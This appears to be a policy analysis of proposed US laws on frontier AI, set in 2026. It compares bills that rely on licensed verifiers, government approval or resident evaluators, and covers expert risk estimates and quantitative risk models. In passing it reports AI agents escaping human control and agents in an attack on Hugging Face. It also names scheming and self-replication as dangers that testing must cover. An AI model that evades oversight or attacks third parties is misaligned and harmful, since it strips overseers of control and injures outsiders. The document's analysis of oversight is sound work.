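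A better safeguard is the Under Secretary's power to order extra assessments to reproduce or validate earlier findings, though the bill does not require the Under Secretary to use it. If officials regularly sent a second IVO to repeat the first one's work, a verifier that flattered its clients would run a real risk of being exposed.

Lawsuits would add little pressure, because an IVO that held a licence when it made the assessment is immune from claims over a catastrophe unless its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. The victim must prove this by clear and convincing evidence, and an IVO that followed the rules can't be guilty of wilful misconduct. The immunity covers even a verifier that was careless, though without some protection few firms would enter a business where one mistake could bring claims for billions of dollars.

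Verifiers have a large advantage over a government agency because they can pay for skill without federal limits on salaries. A developer in the top tier has spent at least $10 billion on AI in three years, so a fee of $20 million a year would be a small expense for it and would still pay for a capable team. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls the bill the most promising proposal so far, partly because licensed verifiers can change their methods as models change. Technical standards written into a statute would be much harder to update.

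The best-qualified candidates may have trouble getting a licence, though. An applicant must show that it is independent of the AI industry, and the rules will cover its funding and staff. METR has more experience of this work than almost anyone, but a strict Under Secretary might reject it because of its ties to AI companies. A lax one would license firms with stronger commercial ties than METR's.

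### A new office without a budget

The Commerce Secretary appoints the Under Secretary, who then has 180 days to write three sets of rules: minimum requirements for safety frameworks, a licensing system for IVOs, and criteria for deciding when a change to a model or framework is significant. The minimum requirements could do a lot of good. An Under Secretary could require every framework to state a tolerable probability of catastrophe. None of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored in 2025 stated one.

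The bill authorises no money or staff for this, and the fees developers pay cover only the cost of a public register. The office would have to read incident reports, license and inspect verifiers, settle disputes over redactions and decide when to order a second opinion, all with whatever people the department can spare. CAISI could help, but the bill gives it no role.

The schedule is also slow. If Congress passed a bill with these deadlines on 1 March 2027, the licensing rules would be due at the end of August. Developers must hire an IVO within a year of the first licence going to a firm with capacity to take them on. If that licence came in late November 2027, they would have until late November 2028, and the first report could arrive as late as May 2029. If no suitable firm got a licence, the duty would never begin. The Secretary's power to suspend models would apply at once, so officials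 could issue orders without any verifier's advice for about the first two years.

Private verifiers would partly protect the risk estimate from political interference. An administration could not suppress an IVO's report as easily as officials reportedly paused CAISI's in the summer, because the developer must publish a redacted version and state attorneys general can ask to receive the report. The Secretary's decision on whether to stop a model lacks this protection. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary but may overrule them, and could ignore a referral about a politically favoured company. Officials could also pressure a verifier through its licence.

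The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, would provide another check. It would report every year on how many IVOs exist, whether they can meet demand, and how independent they are from the industry. Because the GAO does not answer to the Commerce Department, it could say openly if the department was licensing weak firms. But it could only recommend changes, and its first report would be due within a year of the bill's passage, probably before any developer had to have a verifier.

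### State laws and Trahan's revision

The July bill would have stopped states from imposing their own requirements on AI developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits, and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* identifies the targeted laws as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and Illinois' SB 315. These make up nearly all the state law on the subject.

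The July version was narrower than the June draft, which would have overridden state rules on how companies build AI. But it had no end date, whereas the June freeze would have lasted three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July version left general laws alone, so California's suit against OpenAI under unfair-competition and public-nuisance law could probably have continued.

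Representative Scott Peters, a Democratic sponsor, defended a single national standard as better than a "fifty-state patchwork". The gain for developers would have been modest at first, because the three state laws are so similar. The Act would also have stopped states from going further, for example by requiring independent testing throughout development, as Newsom proposed in November.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects to the override and to the lack of a route for whistleblowers. The bill lets members of the public report incidents confidentially, and employees could use that channel, but it would not protect them from being fired for doing so. The June draft contained such protections.

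On 19 November Trahan released a summary of an updated bill, with the text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that the new version no longer overrides stronger state laws. It still relies on IVOs, places a regulator in the Commerce Department and lets the government block dangerous models. They call it the least prescriptive of the three main bills before Congress, because it sets no binding federal safety standards. (The other two are the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act.)

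Trahan may have lost Republican support by making the change. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party for the July bill. Obernolte, who had wanted a national override from the start, has not formally joined the new version, though Trahan says they are still talking. According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three proposals with backers in both parties. Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027, which strengthens Trahan's position there, but President Trump could still veto the bill. H.R. 9925 was still in committee in September and will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January.

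Most known endorsements are of the July text. Nat Purser of AVERI called it the strongest AI safety proposal to date but asked for further changes, in a statement that Capitol Releases reprinted. She had welcomed the narrower override, so dropping it entirely probably did not reduce her support. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, also supported the July text. AVERI and Fathom both exist to promote outside verification, so their enthusiasm is weaker evidence than support from a group with no stake in the method.

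### Anthropic's draft

In October 2026 Anthropic was circulating its own draft of a federal AI bill among lawmakers, and Politico published a leaked copy on 16 October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make dangerous models legally harder to block than they are now.

| | FRONTIER Act, July version | Anthropic's draft |
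|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Need a federal licence | Certify themselves |
| Who can block a model | The Commerce Secretary | A federal court, if the Commerce Department petitions it |
| The court's role | Reviews a final order for reasonableness | Decides every question afresh |
| Federal rules | The Under Secretary writes and updates them | The department may not set standards for evaluators or for a safe model |
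| State laws on frontier AI | Overridden | Overridden; states also may not suspend a model over catastrophic risk |

Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicts that self-certified evaluators will compete to offer "the least bothersome audits" at the lowest possible price. He assumes that developers would choose and pay their evaluators. They would probably choose and pay IVOs too, so the main difference is that IVOs need a licence. A firm that sold easy approvals could lose its licence under the FRONTIER Act, but under Anthropic's draft it could continue operating for as long as developers hired it.

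To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to make a detailed case to a court that the model posed a risk, separate from anything an evaluator had found. The court would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators. It would have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, points out that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm to the public from leaving the model on sale.

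In the invented example, the developer's experts would defend an estimate of 1 in 100,000 and the department's experts would defend 1 in 1,000, and a judge without special knowledge of AI would have to choose between them. A judge who found both plausible would probably refuse the order, because the department is the one asking for it and withdrawing a popular product would certainly cause harm.

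A court that doesn't have to defer to officials is a strong protection against political capture, and Anthropic had reason to want one after it lost two models because of an official's letter in June. Hashim accepts that this history explains the draft. He quotes the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks the company is more worried about enforcement against itself than about whether the government can enforce rules on everyone. The June episode is a reason for a prompt hearing before a judge, which the FRONTIER Act lacks, but hardly a reason to let evaluators certify themselves.

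Hashim also says the draft improves on the FRONTIER Act by including good provisions on company security and by addressing both automated AI research and models that escape containment.

After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that future policy proposals would deal with some of the other complaints. But if Congress passed the draft first, any improvement would need another act of Congress, because the draft would override the state laws and leave the Commerce Department unable to write stricter rules.

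## Bills that would require government approval before release

Under the FRONTIER Act, a model could go on sale before anyone outside the company had assessed it. Two proposals from early December 2026 would involve the government sooner. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The same week, Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Hashim and colleagues call these proposals the strongest and most comprehensive AI bills so far. Both would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in force, but they differ on who would test the models.

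### The MONITOR Act

The MONITOR Act would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues describe this as a full licensing regime that would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The Act would at least make the legal position clear, because releasing such a model without approval would be illegal. When OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 in June, officials had asked it to wait but no law obliged it to.

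Under the MONITOR Act, the government would rely on IVOs, the private verifiers that the FRONTIER Act also uses, to run the evaluations. Even after a favourable report, a model could not be released until an official agreed. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would let a model stay on sale after a bad report unless the Commerce Secretary acted.

The official's decision may not add much if the verifier has done all the testing. In the invented example from the first section, suppose the IVO estimates the yearly risk at 1 in 100,000, and the official suspects that the outsider's estimate of 1 in 1,000 is more accurate. To defend a refusal in court, the official would have to find a fault in the IVO's work, which requires staff who could have done that work themselves. A regulator without such staff would probably approve whatever the verifiers approved.

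Hashim and colleagues describe only the FRONTIER Act as having no binding federal safety standards, which implies that the MONITOR Act has some. The strictness of those standards would matter as much as the approval requirement, because a regulator could refuse a model only for failing to meet them.

Approval at release also comes too late for incidents like the Hugging Face attack, which involved unreleased models. Before he introduced the bill, Schiff called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions he had heard, and argued that the law should require every company to accept them (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026). These monitors could notice problems months before a developer applied for approval.

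### The SAFE AI Act

The Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies deployed them, either to the public or to their own staff. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, companies would also face civil penalties for violations, and the government could use an emergency power against models that pose "a serious and immediate danger".

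The government would therefore estimate the risk itself, set the limit and have the power to stop a release. The developer would still assess its models, but officials would no longer depend on its figures or on those of a verifier it had hired.

This would take more staff than the government has. If six developers each had ten resident evaluators, paid close to the ordinary federal maximum of about $200,000, salaries alone would cost about $12 million a year, more than CAISI's appropriation for fiscal 2026. Hiring sixty qualified people at that pay would be harder than getting the money.

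Requiring tests before internal use would close a gap in most of the laws and bills described so far. Such a requirement might have covered the models behind the Hugging Face attack, depending on how the final text defines deployment. A developer could argue that a model in a test environment has not been deployed, even internally, much as lawyers now argue about research under the EU's AI Act.

The draft would also regulate how developers build models. CAISI could require a company to specify and keep to limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow or on what goes into developing them. It could also require a set level of meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that CAISI could use these powers to effectively ban fully automated AI research. They write that no other bill before Congress deals directly with AI that builds better AI. An approval rule for finished models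 would do little about that danger, because a developer could build several generations of models internally before trying to sell one.

Developers would also be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. A company in OpenAI's position after the Hugging Face attack could not defeat a claim merely by showing that it did not intend its agents to attack anyone. This liability gives developers a reason to look for risks that the government's tests miss, although, as with other liability, the incentive is weaker for catastrophes.

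The sponsors promise strong oversight with "due process", and the bill will have to specify what process a developer gets if its model fails. Unless a statute provides otherwise, the Administrative Procedure Act lets a company ask a federal court to overturn an arbitrary final agency decision. As under the FRONTIER Act, the judge would review the agency's reasoning, not the risk itself. The model would normally stay off the market during the appeal. A developer that won after a year would have permission to release an outdated model, so an appeal would be useful only if it took weeks.

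Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law. The Commerce Secretary, however, could issue emergency orders to stop models almost immediately, before the standards and resident evaluators meant to inform those decisions were in place. Hashim and colleagues consider the 18-month delay the draft's biggest problem. Some delay is unavoidable because the government would first have to write standards and hire evaluators, but Congress could bring in the easier duties, such as incident reporting, much sooner.

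Neither proposal will become law in its present form this year. Schiff would have to reintroduce his bill in the new Congress. Beyer says he and his colleagues are still seeking advice on theirs.

### How much risk would be too much

Phrases such as "unacceptably dangerous" let whoever applies them decide how much risk is too much. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes that the government regulate companies according to assessments of the risk they create, for example with a limit of less than 1% existential risk per month. The paper describes this kind of regime as ideal in principle, but warns that it would need more preparation than simpler rules and might be difficult to run competently.

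The example shows why it helps to write the number down. A company that ran a 1% risk every month would have about an 11% chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a year, more than a thousand times the illustrative limit of 1 in 10,000 used in the first section. Many people would object if a regulator announced a 1% limit. They could hardly object to the phrase "unacceptably dangerous", although an official applying it might have the same risk in mind.

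### Testing without a veto

An older bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would put the testing in the Department of Energy, which runs the national nuclear weapons laboratories and is used to handling secrets. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. The testing programme would include red-teaming, third-party evaluations and examination of a system's training data and weights. The department could also ask for the underlying code, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

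U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would bar developers from deploying an advanced AI system unless they take part in the programme and give the department what it asks for. Developers that refuse would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The bill sets no safety threshold that a system must meet, although Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) describes it as keeping advanced systems off the market until they meet the required safety criteria. The bill's stated purpose is to give Congress the data it needs to regulate AI later.

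The bill before the U.S. Congress also requires the department to submit a plan for permanent oversight that uses the test results to recommend standards, certification and licensing. The plan must cover what testing has revealed about several dangers, including weapons, self-replication, scheming and automated AI development. Hawley and Blumenthal would in effect start with compulsory testing and let Congress decide whether to require approval after seeing what the tests could measure. This order is sensible if the science is immature, but it depends on there being time for two rounds of legislation.

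OpenAI proposed a different kind of compulsory test in "Democratic Governance of Frontier AI", a plan for a federal framework published on 2 June 2026. Khan (2026), in a paper also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, goes through the plan line by line for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Under OpenAI's plan, the most capable models would have to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release, once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity. CAISI would assess a model's capabilities and safeguards and recommend improvements, but it could not approve or block the release. The developer would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded. If CAISI missed a statutory deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

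OpenAI had wanted more government control in 2023, when it openly advocated licensing for powerful frontier models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

| Design | Who tests | What the developer needs before release |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | IVOs | Government approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | Compliance with government standards, and no order blocking the release |
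| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | The Energy Department, with some third-party tests | Participation in the testing programme |
| OpenAI's plan | CAISI | A completed evaluation, whatever it found, or a missed deadline |

### When the agency runs out of time

Suppose developers submit three models a month and the agency has enough staff to evaluate only two. If the law allows a model's release when the agency misses a 30-day deadline, about twelve models a year will reach the public without a finished evaluation. If the law requires approval, about twelve models will be waiting at the end of the first year, and a developer that submits a model then will wait about six months.

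Khan argues that OpenAI's deadline rule would make the evaluation weakest when CAISI was most overloaded. She suggests that Congress either fund CAISI in line with its workload or give it a limited extension when it is late, instead of automatically allowing the model's release. A two-week extension would help when a test produced a surprising result, but it would not clear a permanent backlog.

The default also affects how people behave before the deadline. A developer that can release its model on day 31 gains by answering questions slowly, so the period should begin only when the evaluators have everything they asked for. If the agency's silence keeps a model off the market, officials have a reason to delay, because they would be blamed for a disaster but very little for a useful product that arrived late. They could always ask for one more test. The Administrative Procedure Act lets a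 court order an agency to act if it has delayed unreasonably, but courts rarely move as quickly as developers release models.

Defaults also determine what happens when the agency finishes on time but can't decide. With a risk limit of 1 in 10,000, an official who finds both estimates in the invented example plausible has no good basis for choosing between them. Under an approval law, the model can't be released because the developer hasn't shown that it is safe enough. Under the FRONTIER Act, the release can go ahead because the Commerce Secretary must find an imminent catastrophic risk before suspending the model (Rep. Trahan's office, *FRONTIER Act section by section*, 2026). Since experts disagree so widely about AI risk, indecision could leave more releases to the default than missed deadlines would.

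The SAFE AI Act leaves unclear whether a developer could release a model before the government finishes evaluating it. The release would have to wait if the developer must first show that the model meets the government's standards, but it could probably go ahead if the Secretary has to issue an order to stop it. The sponsors should specify which rule applies in the final text, because otherwise a developer with a launch date will take the question to court.

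Congress could also use both defaults, requiring approval for a model much more capable than any the agency had tested but letting a minor update go ahead after 30 days unless an official objected. Someone other than the developer should then judge which models count as minor updates.

### The case for approval

On 16 September 2026 twenty organisations and five individuals wrote to the Senate's leaders about AI legislation. ARI (2026) published the letter, whose signatories have little else in common and include Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, the Institute for Family Studies and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. They asked Congress to give the government, rather than AI companies, the power to set mandatory safety standards. They also wanted compulsory independent evaluations and more examination of models before companies deploy them internally or externally.

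Their main argument was that companies decide how much to reveal when disclosure is voluntary. They wrote after a summer in which AI agents had escaped human control, and complained that companies had not been fully transparent about such incidents with unreleased models. They argued that neither the public nor legislators could tell whether companies were keeping their own commitments.

The signatories did not ask for government approval before release. A government can instead set binding standards and enforce them after release, as the EU does. The case for requiring approval is that some harm can't be undone. If a model helps somebody release a pathogen in its first week on sale, an enforcement order in its second month comes too late to prevent the harm. Approval also requires the developer, which has the evidence, to prove that its model is safe. Maloy makes this point about the SAFE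 AI Act, saying that companies should be able to show "they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use.

A common rule could also reduce the competitive disadvantage of being cautious. If the law makes all competing developers wait for approval, none of them gains by cutting its testing short. The rule would do less to reduce pressure from foreign competitors, unless it also covers models they offer to American users.

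Support has grown in the Senate for letting the government block a model. Two days before the letter, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that negotiators were drafting a bill that would grant this power and impose a legal duty of care on AI companies. The bill would also have overridden state AI laws, a step the signatories strongly opposed. Sen. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released her own principles in October (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). Her party takes control of Congress in January, so she will probably have a lot of influence over which bill advances.

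### Delay and large firms

Requiring approval delays good models along with bad ones. A model held for two months cannot help anyone find a drug or repair insecure software in that time. The more releases need approval, the more of these benefits are delayed. A regulator that treated every version as a new model would soon have the backlog described above, even if it was competent and well funded.

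Requiring approval only for public release could also encourage developers to use new models internally. While waiting for permission, a developer could use its new model to build the next one. By the time the first model was approved, the company might be using one a generation ahead, without outside oversight. The SAFE AI Act would require testing before internal deployment, which would slow the developer's own research.

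A licence can also protect the companies that already have one. Khan compares OpenAI's proposed audits and evaluations to a tollbooth that a startup reaches just as it tries to join the frontier. If complying cost $20 million a year, it would add 0.2% to the costs of a developer that spends $10 billion a year and 2% to those of one that spends $1 billion. Waiting for approval would also hurt the smaller company more, because it may have no older product to sell. S. 5616, an earlier bill in the U.S. Congress on extreme AI risks, stated that new requirements should not bar new entrants.

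The effect would be modest if approval applied only to models trained with the most computation, since a company that can pay for such training can probably pay for the tests. It would grow if the government lowered the threshold, or if CAISI reviewed large developers' models faster because it knew their staff. Congress could reduce the burden by charging fees in proportion to revenue.

### Industry influence over the regulator

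The concern that large AI companies will use licensing to shut out competitors fits OpenAI's position in 2023 better than it fits what developers want now. OpenAI's 2026 plan would not let CAISI block a release, and Anthropic's leaked draft bill would leave that power to the courts. If these companies expected to control a licensing agency, they would presumably be asking for one.

The experts in an earlier study were also more worried about weak rules than about strict ones. Kevin Wei and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture in the United States. The experts were mainly concerned that it would lead to no regulation, to weak regulation, or to regulation that put too much emphasis on some goals over others. They most often named these channels of influence:

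| Channel | What companies do | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Shape which problems officials think about | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby and otherwise press for particular policies | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influence researchers, for example through funding | 10 |
| Information management | Control what officials learn | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | Benefit from officials' deference to prestigious people | 7 |
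| Media capture | Influence news coverage | 7 |

The counts show how many interviews raised each channel, not how often companies use it or how well it works. The sample of seventeen people is also small, and experts who study AI policy may regard as capture what a lobbyist would consider ordinary persuasion. For an approval agency, however, information management deserves more attention than its fourth place suggests, because the agency makes decisions about particular models and the developer holds most of the evidence.

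In a more recent example, OpenAI's plan would have CAISI work with developers on ways to measure recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, and developers would supply measurements. Khan thinks this could give companies more lasting influence than the wording of the law would, because whoever defines the benchmark decides what counts as dangerous. She accepts that some help from companies is unavoidable, but recommends that the government publish its methods, have independent scientists validate them, and keep the final say over their content.

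Anthropic's position has changed several times. In 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a law requiring developers to disclose their testing methods and plans for reducing risk. On 10 June 2026 the company proposed a testing regime modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration's, under which the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed. Two days later the export-control order took Fable 5 off the market, and by October Anthropic was circulating the draft that leaves a court to decide whether to block or reverse a deployment.

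The change could reflect a commercial interest or a sincere loss of faith in officials, and either motive would produce much the same draft. Hashim interprets it as business interests prevailing over safety concerns. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, describes a public reaction that was possible only because someone leaked the text.

So far Congress does not seem to have followed either company's lead, since all three main bills would let the government block dangerous models. But none of the bills has passed, and a lack of regulation was one of the outcomes the experts feared in 2024. Ordinary gridlock could explain why none has passed just as well as lobbying could.

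Lobbyists would have more reason to target an approval agency than a body that only publishes reports, and both December bills would leave the agency open to industry influence. Under the MONITOR Act, the regulator would see the evidence largely through verifiers paid by developers. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators would see the evidence directly, but they would work alongside better-paid company staff, some of whom might later offer them jobs. Khan finds that OpenAI's hiring plan for CAISI mentions no specific guardrails against this. Congress could add guardrails to the SAFE AI Act by requiring evaluators to move between companies every year or so and to wait before taking a job at one.

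## Expert panels and shared risk models

An approval law leaves an official to choose between a developer's estimate of 1 in 100,000 and an outsider's estimate of 1 in 1,000. A standing panel of experts could make part of that choice by setting the range of admissible estimates. To govern releases, the panel would have to estimate a particular model's risk within weeks and make clear exactly which event its estimate covered. The EU's scientific panel could in principle send the Commission such an estimate, but by early December the Commission had not announced any alert from the panel.

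### Reports for governments

The International AI Safety Report grew out of the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who also helped to draft the EU's Code of Practice. More than 100 experts contribute, and about 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominate advisers. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, with two short updates between them. The report summarises published research for policymakers and makes no recommendations. It cites test results for named models as evidence, but it does not give its own probability of catastrophe or judge whether any model is safe enough to release.

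The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is newer and broader. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026, over the objection of the United States, where most frontier developers are based. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. Each year, the panel must summarize existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, outside the military domain. The summary must be relevant to policy without prescribing any. The panel's mandate does not include testing models or estimating the probability of a disaster. If Google kept up its pace from this autumn, it would release about thirty models between two annual reports.

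Speeding up a UN panel would probably make it worse. Governments without a frontier developer have reason to trust a body whose members come from every region, and that trust depends on slow nominations and long consultation. Technical assessment needs a small group that has access to unreleased models and can meet the same week a surprising test result arrives. There is a good case for keeping the two bodies separate. The representative body could take on questions that change slowly and depend on values, such as which harms count as catastrophic and how much risk is tolerable, while the technical group could estimate the risk from particular models. But the countries that host the developers would probably dominate the technical group, and a government that distrusted its members would have little reason to accept its estimates.

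### What 272 experts estimated

One has to turn to researchers for numbers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 24 kinds of AI risk over the five years to September 2030. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers.

The researchers emailed people from their own database, let participants nominate colleagues, approached others through professional networks, and opened a form where anyone could volunteer. Of the 826 people they invited from the database or through nominations, 163 completed the survey. Every participant needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research. In all, 272 experts from 37 countries took part, and 214 finished all three rounds, which ran from September to November 2025.

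For each risk, an expert spread 100 points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something intangible, such as democracy. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one.

If organisations and governments carried on as they were, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The researchers also asked about a world with "pragmatic", cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The four risks with the highest figures among the five that the experts rated most severe were:

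| Risk | Business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

Even with mitigations, the experts' estimates for all 24 risks stayed above 5%. The description of the mitigation scenario was deliberately brief, so experts may have pictured anything from strict licensing to a few voluntary standards.

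Saeri and colleagues rule out combining these figures as if the risks were independent, because they never asked for a joint probability and the catastrophes are likely to be correlated. Eighteen independent risks of 10% each would make at least one catastrophe about 85% likely by 2030, but an AI-designed weapon, for instance, could count under both of the first two rows.

The figures are also hard to apply to a particular model, because nobody thinks the risk is spread equally among models and the study gives no basis for dividing it. A 21.5% risk over five years is about 4.7% a year, for dangerous capabilities in all AI systems together. An equal split among 50 frontier models would give roughly 1 in 1,000 each, the same as the outsider's invented estimate from the first section. The study was also too slow for this purpose. Its three rounds took about three months, and the paper appeared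 in June 2026.

The panel may overstate the risk. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk are probably more worried than those who ignore it, and each expert rated the fields they had chosen to work in. A second panel would not necessarily give an independent answer. The paper lists most of its panellists as authors, and its author list includes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who chairs the EU's scientific panel, and Malcolm Murray, who leads the main attempt to build a shared risk model. With so few specialists available, two panels could agree partly because the same people sit on both.

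### How much of the gap is definition

Forecasting tournaments, in which participants compete or earn rewards for accurate predictions, have produced far lower figures. Saeri and colleagues cite tournament estimates of 0.01–0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030, about 30 to 1,000 times lower than 10%. They attribute the difference to their own more lenient definition of a catastrophe, since one tournament counted only events that killed at least 800 million people.

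That could be enough to explain it. If the chance of a disaster is inversely proportional to its death toll, an event 800 times as deadly is 800 times less likely, and 10% becomes 0.0125%. If the chance is inversely proportional to only the square root of the death toll, 10% becomes 0.35%. These two results match the tournaments' range almost exactly, but the match is partly luck, because nobody knows how AI catastrophes are distributed by size. The Delphi experts could also count financial and political harm, which raises their figures, but each figure covers only one kind of risk, which lowers it.

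People disagree about AI risk even when they answer the same question, so differing definitions cannot fully explain the disagreement. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, AI experts gave a median probability of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events, gave 0.38%. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The participants had spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. A panel on frontier models should expect similar disagreement, so it would need a rule for turning a wide range of estimates into a decision.

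### Three estimates and a 1% limit

Suppose three qualified experts estimate a model's risk at 0.001%, 0.1% and 10%, and the law allows a release at 1% or below.

| Rule | Pooled estimate | Release? |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | About 3.4% | No |
| Geometric mean | 0.1% | Yes |
| Median | 0.1% | Yes |
| Highest estimate | 10% | No |

The geometric mean multiplies the three estimates and takes the cube root, so it averages their orders of magnitude. It makes sense if the experts are all estimating the same quantity and are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. The arithmetic mean makes sense if one of the three is right and nobody can tell which. In that case, a regulator that approved 1,000 models with these estimates could expect about 34 catastrophes, nearly all of them from cases where the highest estimate was correct. A regulator trying to limit expected deaths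 should therefore probably use the arithmetic mean, although a single alarmist can then block a release. If one expert says 10%, ten colleagues would have to say 0.1% to bring the mean down to 1%.

Excluding one expert can change a panel's combined estimate as much as changing the formula. Removing the lowest estimate raises the geometric mean from 0.1% to 1%, and removing the highest instead lowers the arithmetic mean to about 0.05%. A law that relied on a panel would therefore need to fix both the formula and the members before anyone knew which AI model they would affect.

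In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay for a forecasting contest, Bates estimates the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%. He argues that averages are misleading when the inputs are uncertain by several orders of magnitude, and prefers to say that the risk is more likely than not below 3%. Both statements can be true even if most of the expected harm comes from a small chance that we live in a much more dangerous world. The Delphi study instead reports averages, which give full weight to high estimates.

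### Agreeing on the inputs

Experts could pool the inputs to their risk estimates instead of the estimates themselves. A shared risk model is a published calculation that sets out how a particular harm would happen and gives each step a value that anyone can dispute. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) propose six steps for building one in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They worked mainly at SaferAI, whose researchers also scored developers' safety frameworks.

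1. Choose scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a target and a method.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at every step, and the damage from a success.
3. Estimate these values for a world without AI, using incident records and past cases. This is the baseline harm.
4. Pick indicators of what an AI model can do, usually scores on standard tests.
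5. Ask experts how each value would change if attackers had an AI model of a given ability. The increase is the harm that AI adds.
6. Combine everything in thousands of simulated draws, which give a range for the total harm.

The fifth step connects the calculation to real models. An expert might be asked how likely a criminal group would be to write a certain kind of malware if task X were the hardest test task its AI model could solve. Once experts have answered for about five tasks of rising difficulty, an assessor can estimate the risk from a new model's test score without calling the panel back, which would suit a regulator with a month to decide.

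Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried the method on nine kinds of cyberattack. Nine of the 43 security specialists they approached agreed to estimate the effect of AI on ransomware attacks against small businesses. A full set was about 50 estimates per expert, covering ten values at five levels of ability, and was done in two rounds with a discussion between them. This takes experts weeks or months of part-time work. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, to play five different security experts.

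People and simulated experts both assessed the ransomware case. They gave similar probabilities but differed widely on quantities such as the number of attackers, and people's estimates of the total added risk were sometimes more than ten times higher. If regulators relied on simulated experts to save time, they would be judging the danger of AI models partly with one developer's product, which on this evidence would tend to give lower estimates than people do.

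Even within a shared model, the result depends on how the human experts' estimates are pooled. Murray and colleagues drew one of nine experts at a time, each with equal probability, which in effect takes an arithmetic mean. A few high estimates pulled the average above the 75th percentile of the results, so a regulator using the median would have got a lower figure from the same experts. The researchers recommend against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

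A shared model shows where a disagreement lies. In the invented example from the first section, the developer and the outsider differ by a factor of five on the share of attacks that get past the safeguards, more than on any other input. If a testing institute settled that input, the gap between their estimates would shrink from a factor of 100 to a factor of 20. The limit of 1 in 10,000 would still fall between the two estimates, so the institute would have to settle something else, but it would know what to test next.

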